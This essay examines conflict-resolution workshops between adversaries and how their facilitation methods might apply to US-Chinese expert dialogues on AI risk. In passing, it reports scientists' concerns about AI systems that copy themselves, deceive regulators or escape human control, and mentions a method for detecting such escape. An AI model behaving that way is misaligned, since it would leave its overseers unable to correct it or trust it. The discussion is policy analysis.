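# Facilitation Techniques for Problem-Solving Workshops Between Adversaries, and Their Use in Talks on AI Risk

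## What is a problem-solving workshop, and where did it come from?

A problem-solving workshop is a private meeting, usually of three to five days, in which unofficial members of rival groups analyse their conflict with the help of a third party, a person or team from neither side that designs and runs the meeting. The participants have some standing at home and may be retired officials, senior academics, journalists or heads of think tanks, but they come without instructions and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Scholars started holding these workshops in the 1960s, first on an armed dispute in South-East Asia and later on Cyprus, Northern Ireland and the Middle East. American and Chinese experts use a similar format for unofficial talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), though the problem is very different.

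Scholars call the wider field interactive conflict resolution. *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Rouhana, 2000) quotes a leading definition by the psychologist Ronald Fisher. It covers problem-solving talks in small groups between "unofficial representatives of identity groups or states engaged in destructive conflict", with an impartial third party of "social scientist-practitioners" as facilitator. A facilitator guides the discussion without proposing or imposing terms. Rouhana gives the group size as four to eight people from each side.

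Workshops differ from negotiations mostly in what participants owe to the people who sent them. Saunders (2000), a former American diplomat, points out in a neighbouring chapter, also titled *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, that negotiators are delegates. They have to bring home a text that can survive ratification and claim that they defended their side's interests even where they compromised. Workshop participants speak for themselves and produce no agreement, which is what the first organisers wanted. Fred Emery, a social scientist at London's Tavistock Institute who helped to run the earliest meetings, explains in *The Rationalization of Conflict* (1966) that people who expect to reach a decision discuss only what seems likely to contribute to it, so the decision has to happen somewhere else if they are to explore "mere possibilities". Emery and his colleagues let the participants decide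 only what to explore and when, and each participant judged for himself what to tell his government.

Mediation also involves an outsider, but the parties usually ask a mediator to help them reach agreement on a defined problem. A workshop does not try to reach a settlement, and Saunders adds that the relationship between the two sides is always on the agenda alongside the concrete dispute. This also distinguishes it from an academic conference, where people present work on a subject and do not discuss their relations with one another. Workshops do borrow from universities, though, and *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) discusses academic auspices and norms as a way to give enemies a novel setting whose norms can compete with those of the conflict.

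Diplomats classify all these meetings by "track", using terms that Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, introduced in 1981. Track I means talks between officials, and Track II means talks between non-officials. Later writers added Track 1.5 for talks that include both officials acting privately and outside experts. The workshop belongs to Track II, but it is not always clearly separate from official talks. Rouhana writes that in the earliest model, political leaders chose who would attend, and Saunders remarks that retired officials often still talk like government experts.

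The method also distinguishes throughout between a side's position and its needs and fears. A position is what a side says it wants. Needs and fears are the concerns behind the position, which any lasting solution has to meet. Before the Oslo agreement of 1993, for instance, the Palestinian position was that Israel must negotiate directly with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and the Israeli position was that it would not. Those positions left nothing to discuss. But the Palestinian demand reflected a need for recognition, which can come in many forms and by degrees, so two sides can at least talk about it. Rouhana lists recognition, along with security and equity, among the basic needs that lie at the root of ethnic and national conflicts, according to the theory behind these workshops.

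### From Burton to Saunders

John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who taught at University College London, held the first workshop because his colleagues dared him to. According to the conflict scholar Mitchell, critics wanted Burton to show that the new behavioural theories of international relations could move a conflict that ordinary diplomacy had left stuck. Burton had contacts in Indonesia, so he chose Konfrontasi, Indonesia's low-level but bitter campaign against the new state of Malaysia and its inclusion of Sabah and Sarawak on the island of Borneo. Representatives of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore met a panel of academics in London for a week in December 1965, and the meetings went on until May 1966. (Herbert Kelman, who heard about them from Burton the following summer, dates the exercise to 1966.)

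Burton had no manual, but he took from social casework the idea that an outsider should support clients without condemning them and help them find their own solutions. He also borrowed the intensive small group from the Tavistock Institute, where members of troubled organisations spent several days studying their own behaviour as a sample of what was going wrong at work. Burton used such groups to examine the conflict between the states. He liked the name "controlled communication" because he wanted to steer people away from posturing and from repeating official bargaining positions.

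The steering did not always work. Emery admits that too many social scientists attended at first, which tempted them to perform for one another. Some of them raised Sabah and Sarawak directly, and the participants responded by defending their governments' public positions. The talks progressed only when the discussion turned to the British forces stationed in Singapore and Malaya, a related question on which the parties' interests converged more. After that, Emery reports, they had little difficulty agreeing on Sabah and Sarawak too.

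It is hard to tell how much this helped bring about the official peace of 1966. Mitchell sees strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed to it. But Emery was on the panel, and Mitchell writes as an admirer of Burton. Power in Jakarta also passed in March 1966 from President Sukarno, whose government had launched Konfrontasi, to General Suharto, which alone would have made a settlement much easier.

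In the autumn of 1966 Burton's team brought Greek and Turkish Cypriots to London for a week. The meeting did not resolve the conflict, but tension on the island eased afterwards and official talks opened in 1968. Later efforts were harder to arrange. The Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 wrecked plans for a workshop on the Horn of Africa, and an Indian-Pakistani meeting on Kashmir collapsed at the last moment when the two countries went to war in 1971. When Burton's centre sounded out Palestinians after the 1967 war, one replied that they would no more talk to Israelis than the British would have talked to the Nazis during the Second World War. Getting adversaries to attend was a large part of the work, and the organisers had very little control over whether they came.

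Leonard Doob, a psychologist at Yale, succeeded in the Horn of Africa where Burton's centre had failed. After consulting the centre's members, he and his colleague William Foltz brought together people from Somalia, Ethiopia and Kenya for a meeting described in *The Fermeda workshop* (Doob, Foltz and Stevens, 1969). Doob's technique drew heavily on sensitivity training, then popular in the United States, in which people in a small group with little or no agenda study how they come across to one another. In 1972 he and Foltz tried it on the Northern Ireland conflict with a group of Belfast residents, whom they took to Stirling in Scotland.

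This workshop drew the harshest criticism in the early literature. Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues (1974), writing from Belfast in *The Destructive Application of Group Techniques To a Conflict*, argued that its goals were ill-defined and contradicted each other. They concluded that the workshop was ineffective on its own terms and harmed many of the people who took part. Alevy, Bunker and colleagues (1974), a group of seven that included Doob and Foltz, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Rationale, Research, and Role Relations in the Stirling Workshop*. The charge of harm comes from opponents of the project, and Rouhana reports it only as something that critics claim. It is still plausible, because the organisers had encouraged people to lower their guard with the other community and then sent them home to Belfast in the bloodiest year of the Troubles.

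Herbert Kelman took the method in the other direction, towards politics. He was an established social psychologist of 39 when he met Burton in the summer of 1966, and that autumn he sat on the panel for the Cyprus workshop. In *The Development of Interactive Problem Solving* (2015), Kelman calls this a turning point in his life, because Burton was putting into practice what Kelman had been working out in theory. Kelman named his version interactive problem solving and spent more than twenty years applying it to the Arab-Israeli conflict, especially between Israelis and Palestinians.

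His early workshops were single events, meant to help each side understand the other's political needs and constraints. Later, he and Nadim Rouhana ran a continuing workshop in which the same high-ranking people met repeatedly over several years. It had the more ambitious aim of working out new ideas jointly and carrying them to leaders and the public on both sides. The Palestinians came only with the PLO's explicit approval and with a PLO member in the group. Israeli law then forbade Israelis to meet PLO representatives, but members of the Israeli parliament, a former ambassador and a future cabinet minister still took part. Rouhana has considerable doubts about the field, and he holds them as someone who has run such a workshop.

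As a senior State Department official, Saunders helped to mediate five Arab-Israeli agreements between 1974 and 1979, by Albin and Jarblad's count. He concedes that he and his colleagues paid only minimal attention to the unofficial workshops then under way. After leaving office in 1981, he came to think that officials could not make peace without such workshops. His approach, sustained dialogue, relies on the same people meeting repeatedly. It grew out of the Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960.

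Saunders describes five stages but does not treat them as rigid. People first decide whether they can bear to meet the enemy. Once in the room, they unload their grievances, often addressing the third party because they cannot look at each other. Then they pick one or two problems to explore in depth, using each to examine the underlying relationship. Next, they discuss what blocks a better course and who could remove the obstacles. Finally, they ask what they themselves might do outside the room.

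Saunders also objects to Fisher's definition, because the Dartmouth Conference never had a third party. A senior participant from each side co-chaired it, and together they set the agenda, enforced the ground rules and reported to governments where appropriate. Two American-Chinese dialogues ran in the same way, including one that the Kettering Foundation and the American Studies Institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences began in 1986. I would side with Saunders on what to call these meetings. But co-chairs who belong to the quarrel may not be able to do everything an outsider does, which matters in practice for talks between Americans and Chinese.

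### Three levels of interaction

Organisers of problem-solving workshops have asked participants to do quite different things. Rouhana surveyed the literature and found that participants can interact at three levels.

The intrapsychic level concerns a person's own feelings. A participant who has lost relatives in the conflict might talk about that loss and whether they can imagine forgiving the other side. Vamik Volkan, a psychoanalyst, and Montville, the diplomat who coined the terminology of tracks, emphasized this level, but none of the four founders did.

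The interpersonal level, which was Doob's focus, concerns how the individuals in the room treat one another. If one participant blamed another's sharp answer on national character, the facilitator would stop the discussion and have both of them look at what had just happened.

At the intergroup level, participants examine relations between the two societies. Israelis and Palestinians, for example, might work out together which collective needs a settlement would have to meet and which concessions each leadership could defend at home. Rouhana places the work of Burton, Kelman and Saunders at this level. Trust and good manners still matter, but only because they make the political work possible.

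These categories overlap in practice. Under Saunders's ground rules, participants should speak "from their hearts as well as their minds", and he wants moderators to welcome some emotion, so a purely political label doesn't quite fit his approach. Even within Kelman's framework, some colleagues gave more weight to personal experience and self-disclosure than Rouhana did. The distinction is still useful, because people who came for political analysis may take a psychological exercise as a breach of the rules. Rouhana thinks the third party should tell participants beforehand which kind of discussion to expect.

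### How a meeting is supposed to change a conflict

All the founders share a theory of change with two steps. The meeting changes the participants, and the participants then change something outside.

In the first step, participants change mainly by learning. They discover that the other side is not a single bloc and that its leaders face constraints, and they come to see its members as people with recognisable needs. They learn this directly from the adversary rather than through their own side's experts. They can then look for options that neither side would have produced alone, and drop those that would threaten something vital to the other side.

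In the second step, which practitioners call transfer, ideas or changed views move from the workshop into official policy or public debate. The founders had different ideas about how this would happen. Burton expected participants to report the results directly to the leaders who had picked them. Kelman looked for influential people who held no office but could brief politicians, write articles and give speeches. Saunders put more weight on a slow change in relations between whole societies, which he thought would eventually give governments more freedom to act.

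Between the two steps lies re-entry, a participant's return to a home society that has not shared the experience. Rouhana saw the effect in his own groups: at each new meeting of the continuing workshop there were signs that participants could not always apply earlier insights to fresh events, especially when relations on the ground had turned ugly, and some of the learning had to start again. He calls this unlearning. At home people hear every incident explained from one point of view only. Those who do hold on to what they learned may still keep quiet for fear of looking like traitors, or wrap the new idea in so many qualifications that little of it survives. (Whether the theory holds up as a whole is a question on which Rouhana could find only anecdotal evidence.)

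Kelman and Cohen noted in 1976 that the conditions for producing change may also conflict with the conditions for transferring it. The choice of participants shows why. A minister's close adviser can take an idea straight to the minister, but has a public position to defend and little freedom to reconsider it. An independent scholar is freer to reconsider, but officials at home may have no need to listen.

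## How do AI risk talks among scientists differ from the conflicts the method was built for?

Both kinds of participant join the unofficial talks on AI between Chinese and Western experts, but mostly in separate series of meetings. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run a dialogue for former officials and policy scholars. Computer scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Neither series follows Burton's or Kelman's design closely, and the conflict behind them differs enough from those the founders worked on that some of their techniques may not work as they once did.

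### The unofficial dialogues

Brookings and CISS started their dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by CISS researchers. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that unofficial US-Chinese dialogues cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, roughly meaning that humans can no longer direct or oversee an AI system. The two sides have also published three reports on terminology.

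These talks are similar in form to Saunders's sustained dialogue. The two institutions lead them together, so neither is the outsider that Burton's method called for. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former US officials who take part, described the talks in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass called their progress "very jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly became much more productive.

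IDAIS began in October 2023. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. At the latest one, held over three days at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, scientists and governance experts drafted and signed a joint statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the Venice meeting, participants spent the first half of the programme on the statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the second half, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

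| Meeting | Date | What the signatories addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI risks |
| Beijing | 2024 | "Red lines" that AI developers should not cross, such as systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators |
| Venice | 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Deceptive and misaligned AI; red lines and research on systems that are safe by design |
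| London | April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash is a better comparison than Kelman's workshops because it also relied on scientists' authority over a dangerous technology.

Other exchanges are looser. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes in *Ahead of Beijing* how its team spoke about loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and then held private side meetings. One team member presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control. Exchanges can also take place through a third country, such as Singapore. Chinese institutes and Western laboratories contributed to the Singapore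 AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a shared research agenda that does not analyse relations between the contributors' countries.

### The official dialogue at the end of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, then did not formally discuss them again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. Officials held a first session in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange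 due in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

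Unofficial experts therefore have someone to pass ideas to, which they lacked between 2024 and 2026. The incident channel also gives them a practical problem to work on. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks what counts as an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line.

### Rival states with a common danger

The Israelis and Palestinians in Kelman's workshops came from societies that claimed the same land and had killed many of each other's people. American and Chinese AI experts bring no comparable losses to their talks. Edelman says their dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the governments do not trust each other. Both sides worry about an accident. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

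Exercises aimed at grief or forgiveness should therefore help little, and the stage in which Saunders's participants unload their grievances should be short. Questions about needs and fears still make sense, but they will probably draw a different kind of answer. A Palestinian could speak of his own fear of expulsion, whereas an American arms-control scholar can only explain what her government fears, which she can do accurately for an hour without disclosing anything.

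Identity still matters in AI risk talks, though. AI Safety in China cites Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who writes that China would not accept being "folded passively into" testing and compliance rules that the United States alone had defined. This is a demand for equal standing, close to the needs for recognition and equity in Rouhana's list. A facilitator who treated American safety tests as the neutral starting point would face the same objection.

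Some AI dangers also threaten both countries at once, such as a terrorist with a capable model or a system that nobody can control. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Territorial disputes rarely offer such a common problem, and small groups that mix the two sides should work well on it. The Konfrontasi talks also began to make progress on a shared problem, but the participants then returned to the territories they were fighting over. AI experts could discuss terrorists for years without returning to the race between their own governments.

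### Facts that go out of date

The basic facts about Cyprus changed little from one meeting to the next. AI experts who meet twice a year have to start each round by finding out what has changed. The London signatories stated that in two years the leading AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at designing and troubleshooting certain laboratory work in biology. They also expected that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had held before. (The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).)

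Policy can change just as quickly. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, and by the time the study appeared, the United States had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources.

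Joint fact-finding, in which the disputing sides agree on the questions, the methods and the experts, should be more valuable in AI risk talks than it was in the older conflicts, because more of the disagreement is about facts. The findings may be out of date within a year, so an agreed method of testing is probably more useful than any single result.

The two countries also have very little history of AI crises with each other to learn from. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Experts could work through that question in a tabletop exercise, where players discuss how to respond as a simulated crisis unfolds.

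Speed helps a facilitator in one way, because governments may not have a position yet on a new question, so participants have no official line to recite. Brookings presents this as a strength of its dialogue, which can take up issues before governments have settled their views. On older disputes, such as American export controls on AI chips, participants know the official line very well, and getting them past it should be about as hard as it was for Burton.

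### Evidence that companies hold

Kelman's participants already had most of the evidence they needed, since they knew what their own societies feared and what their leaders could accept. Scientists in an AI dialogue often lack the most important evidence because private companies hold it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that developers usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. The London signatories want governments to build their own capacity to test models for biological risks, so that developers do not judge those risks alone.

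Lack of access to the models is probably the biggest obstacle to joint fact-finding. Two delegations could agree on every question and method and still be unable to examine a model. They could invite company employees who have the data, but those employees also have a commercial position to defend, much as a minister's adviser has a political one.

### Things that participants should not tell each other

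Workshops usually have a rule against quoting participants outside the room. The rule protects speakers from their own side, but it doesn't help when the danger is what the rival learns in the room.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four such dangers. Joint safety research may make AI systems more capable everywhere, since some safety techniques also improve performance. It may help the rival more. It may reveal secrets, for instance when experts compare tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon. And it may let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for cooperation. Their argument is conceptual, and several of them work for the organisation that runs IDAIS or have signed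 its statements, so they could be expected to favour cooperation. Still, their historical example is good. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

A facilitator in an AI dialogue therefore can't only encourage candour. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what can't be discussed. Small groups would need those limits most, because two specialists enjoying a technical problem can easily say too much. Simulations should help, since players can respond to an invented system without describing a real one.

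### Colleagues with uncertain influence

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. AI scientists already share the academic norms that Kelman and Cohen had to borrow for their workshops, so mixed groups should get to work quickly. Three days have been enough to produce a signed statement.

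The speed is less impressive if the people who accept the invitation were already worried about the same things. A joint signature can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Emery's warning about decisions also applies, since scientists who must sign a public text by the last day have a reason to avoid ideas that won't fit in it. The Brookings dialogue has more room to explore because its members meet repeatedly and, as Edelman points out, governments can deny any connection with its results.

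It is harder to say which officials listen to the scientists. Zhang said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy, but he is one of the founders. Chinese scientists do seem to have access to top leaders. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that AI which improves itself could escape human control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Shanghai's Party Secretary also met a foreign scientist, the Nobel laureate and IDAIS signatory Geoffrey Hinton, in July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). None of this shows that an official acted on what a scientist said. On the American side, Hass has heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it.

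The scientists are therefore likely to be weakest at transfer, which former officials may do better. Re-entry should be easier for the scientists, because a professor who signs a statement with Chinese colleagues risks much less at home than the Belfast residents did in 1972, and so has less reason to keep quiet about it.

### Missing companies and countries

Burton's first workshop also had an absent party, the British government, but the problem is larger with AI. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed completely, a company, or a developer in a third country, could still release a dangerous model. Edelman observes that no state has a monopoly on AI, which private firms largely invented, and that "intergovernmental" talks generally leave companies out. Sun insists that US-Chinese cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", and Cai wants the Global South included.

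Those countries might not choose the same agenda. Before one international meeting in the summer of 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Two delegations of worried scientists could agree on a list of dangers that many governments would not make their top priority.

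Sessions in which each side meets alone are designed for two sides, and an engineer from a Singaporean institute or an American company would not clearly belong to either. Giving every party its own delegation would soon make the group too large for the kind of discussion Burton and Kelman wanted. A simulation can include these parties more easily, because the organisers can assign one player to act for the company and another for the third country.

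## What does the third-party facilitator do?

Besides choosing the participants, Herbert Kelman's teams proposed the main lines of the agenda and briefed each side separately for four or five hours before the two met. The joint meeting lasted about two and a half days, with three to six people from each side and usually three on the panel that ran it. Kelman describes the method in an article for *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*, a journal issue on his work edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe (2010).

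Once the meeting starts, Kelman's third party stays out of the argument, so it can influence the meeting only through ground rules and comments on what the participants say and do.

### Kelman's ground rules

Participants hear the rules at least three times: when Kelman recruits them, at the separate briefing and when the meeting opens. There are seven.

The others depend on confidentiality. Nobody, including the third party, may tell outsiders who said what. Kelman also allowed no audience, publicity or record, and he refused to tape sessions although recordings would have helped his research. When he used workshops for teaching, his graduate students had to join the third party and follow its rules. Some of these panels had 25 members, with five students at a time sitting at the table while the others watched through a one-way mirror, with the participants' knowledge. In the early years,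 Israelis and Palestinians ran political risks, and sometimes legal or physical ones, just by attending. Later most of them no longer minded who knew they had attended, but Kelman kept the rule because people will only try out an idea if nobody can hold them to it afterwards.

Participants should also talk to each other, not to the third party or to people at home. In a public debate, people listen for tactical purposes and often speak for the record. Kelman wants them to listen until they understand the other side's view, and to speak so that the other side understands theirs. This is harder when somebody may be reporting back. In May 2024, DefenseScoop reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that a former senior US official who takes part in unofficial US-Chinese talks on military AI assumes someone at every meeting is there to collect information on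 the Americans. The official doesn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence gets the message across faster. A participant who thinks this way is speaking to Beijing as well as to the other participants.

The discussion should be analytical, which for Kelman means finding out what each side needs and fears, and how their reactions to each other make the conflict worse. He expects anger and outrage in a bitter conflict and treats them as material for the analysis. If a Palestinian lost his temper over a checkpoint, for example, the group could ask what checkpoints mean to the people who have to pass through them.

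A related rule is that the two sides treat the conflict as a shared problem and leave aside who is to blame. Participants have to accept only that looking for something both could live with is likely to get them further than arguing about history and law. They can still believe their cause is just, and they don't have to concede that both sides are equally wrong.

Workshop participants don't have to agree on anything. Kelman counted a workshop as a success if people left with a better understanding of the other side, their own priorities and how the conflict works. He made an exception for a group of influential Israelis and Palestinians who met from 1994 to 1999 to write joint papers on issues the Oslo agreement had put off. The IDAIS scientists are a similar exception because they meet to sign a statement.

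Both sides have an equal right to a serious hearing in the workshop, whatever their power outside it. Israelis may not dismiss a Palestinian concern on the ground that Palestinians have a weak bargaining position, and Palestinians may not dismiss an Israeli concern on the ground that Israelis are oppressors. Under the same rule, an American in an AI dialogue could not dismiss a Chinese fear just because American companies have stronger models, and a Chinese participant could not dismiss an American fear just because Washington restricts chip sales. Participants can still discuss the inequality of power between them, and Kelman thinks they should.

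Under the last rule, the third party may not take positions or sides, give advice, judge the participants' ideas, or settle disputes about historical facts or international law. But it can ask questions, and Kelman even lets it challenge participants.

### Three kinds of intervention

Kelman and Cohen distinguished three kinds of intervention in 1976, and Kelman still used the same three in 2010.

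An observation on content is about what people have said. The facilitator might sum up a long exchange, ask someone to clarify a point, or point out a similarity between the two sides that neither has noticed.

In an observation on process, the facilitator points out how participants are treating each other and suggests that this may reflect the relationship between their societies. For example, if Israelis at a workshop kept asking for guarantees and the Palestinians grew more offended with each request, the facilitator could ask whether the two leaderships were stuck in the same pattern.

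A theoretical input is a concept from research that might help the group to understand the matter under discussion. Kelman makes these only occasionally.

It is hard to say which of these helps most. In his 1983 review, *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, Ronald Fisher found that the studies lacked rigour and warned against concluding too early that the method had been shown to work. In 2000, Rouhana still could not tell from published accounts which tools third parties used or how active and directive they were. Practitioners have left few detailed examples of a facilitator at work, partly because of confidentiality.

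### The "75% safety level"

The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop also recalled an exchange about acceptable error rates that would have tested any facilitator. A Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans could hardly believe it and asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident. He said yes, and asked what that would cost: "One dead American?" The former official thought the Chinese official may have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious".

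This account comes from one side, from memory and without names. DefenseScoop doesn't mention a facilitator or report how the conversation continued. The interventions below are hypothetical examples of Kelman's three types.

An observation on content could start with the number. The facilitator might say: "We have heard 75% and 25%, but I'm not sure what they are percentages of. Could you each tell us what you were counting?" A 75% safety level could be the share of test scenarios a system must pass before further trials, how confident testers want to be that the accident rate is much lower than 25%, or the share of uses without an accident. In the last case, if each use were independent of the others, the chance of getting through ten uses without an accident would be 0.75 to the power of 10, or about 6%, and it is hard to imagine any army wanting that weapon. The Americans took everything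 short of "safe" to be an accident, which may not be what the Chinese official meant. The facilitator's question also lets him correct himself without apologising.

The facilitator could then point out that by discussing acceptable error rates, both sides had accepted that the rate would not be zero. They had not discussed whose deaths they were accepting. The remark was ugly partly because it answered that question, since the person who died was American. Each government might tolerate a higher risk to the other side's pilots than to its own, and any joint standard for these weapons would have to address that.

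To make an observation on process, the facilitator would describe what had just happened between the delegations, for example: "A moment ago we were discussing machines that make mistakes. Then somebody made a remark, nobody was sure whether he meant it, and some of you heard it as a statement of what American lives are worth. If one of these weapons killed a pilot by mistake, would Washington and Beijing react in the same way?" The former official believes that they would, and that neither country would accept the other's word that a death was an accident. The comment concerns relations between the two countries, so it stays within the political discussion that the participants came for, whereas asking the Chinese official why he jokes about death would fall outside it.

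For a theoretical input, the facilitator could borrow from research on attribution, the way people explain one another's behaviour. As Demirdöğen (2011) explains in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, people tend to put an enemy's hostile acts down to character and friendly acts down to circumstances, so their picture of the enemy never has to change. The facilitator could say this in two sentences. Anything longer would probably do harm, because people who are angry about a remark don't want a lecture. To make both sides examine themselves, she could then ask the Americans how they would have taken the same line from one of their own generals, and the Chinese how they would have taken an American joke about one dead Chinese pilot.

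It would usually make sense to start with content, because clarifying the point might reduce the offense. A facilitator who started with process could spend an hour on offense caused by a clumsy translation. But if the Americans were too angry to listen to an answer about percentages, she would have to deal with the anger first. Kelman's rules don't determine which should come first, and Saunders calls the practice an art, not a science.

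The story also raises a problem with confidentiality. The former official named nobody, which is all that Kelman's rule requires. But few Chinese officials can have attended those meetings, so their colleagues in Beijing could probably work out who had said it. The dialogue groups that Saunders describes usually have a stricter rule that nobody speaks publicly about the substance of the discussion unless everyone agrees. Under that rule, the former official would have needed the Chinese participants' consent to tell the story.

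### Does a third party have to be neutral?

Practitioners disagree about how independent of the conflict a facilitator must be. If the facilitator asks how Washington and Beijing would react to an accident, the question sounds different coming from a Swiss professor than from a retired American general.

Kelman accepted facilitators with ties to the conflict. He was a Jewish refugee from Vienna, and Rouhana, who ran the continuing workshop with him, is a Palestinian citizen of Israel. Their panel also included Saunders and the conflict scholar Mitchell. Such a panel can be balanced as a whole even if its individual members are not. A member close to one side may notice an insult or evasion that an outsider would miss, and that side may accept a hard question from them more readily. In Kelman's view, because the parties don't trust each other, they need to trust the panel to keep their secrets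 and protect their interests. The university setting also helps, because guests there more readily accept the panel's rules on how to talk.

Fisher's model, third-party consultation, puts more weight on professional skill and impartiality. He reviewed work in organisations and local communities as well as between states. The model assumes that trained consultants can use much the same method in a company as in a border dispute, and that they have no stake in either.

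Saunders thinks this requires too much expertise, because there will never be enough trained social scientists for all the groups that could use a dialogue. He accepts that some professional skill would be lost without them. He also wants moderators to share the experience of the dialogue instead of remaining detached or acting as teachers. He would presumably have little use for theoretical inputs unless the moderator offered them as one participant among others.

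A directive mediator goes further than any of these, and may openly favour one side. Winkler (2013), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution Using Herbert C. Kelman's Approach "Interactive Problem Solving"*, adopts a definition of mediation in which the outsider tries to change how the parties see things. Saunders saw this when he flew around the Middle East with Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, after the war of October 1973. Kissinger's strategy was to mediate a series of partial agreements to build momentum and credibility. The United States was arming Israel at the time, but Egypt still accepted him as mediator, and may have wanted him because this allowed him to put pressure on Israel.

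No country has comparable leverage over both the United States and China, and an unofficial facilitator has none. If a mediator answered the 75% remark by proposing 99%, the proposal would carry no more weight than anyone else's opinion in the room.

In 1991, Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach, who studied mediation in Central America, described another kind of mediator, the "insider-partial", who comes from within the conflict and has ties to one side. People trust these mediators because they know them, and because the mediators will still be there to live with the results. Saunders complains that outside mediators too often leave once the parties have signed an agreement.

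Some people could serve as insiders in US-Chinese talks on AI. Andrew Yao, a co-founder of IDAIS, taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, so he knows how scientists work in both countries. But Americans who don't know him may see him only as a member of the Chinese delegation. A pair of insiders, one trusted in each capital, would be more useful, and co-chairs are quite close to being such a pair.

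### Two chairs and no outsider

The number of AI dialogues with an outside facilitator is hard to establish because such details of private talks tend to stay private. The Brookings-CISS series has no third party. IDAIS is harder to classify, since a non-profit organises the meetings but their authority comes from the founding scientists. DefenseScoop doesn't report who convened the military AI talks, although experts from other countries took part and the May 2024 round was held in Thailand, outside both delegations' home countries.

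Some outside bodies convene talks of this kind. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, published a draft code of conduct for military AI in 2021 after consulting American, Chinese and other experts. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation better known for its work in the Middle East, had brought staff from American AI companies to Geneva in 2023 to meet Chinese experts. Much less is public about what their facilitators do during the sessions.

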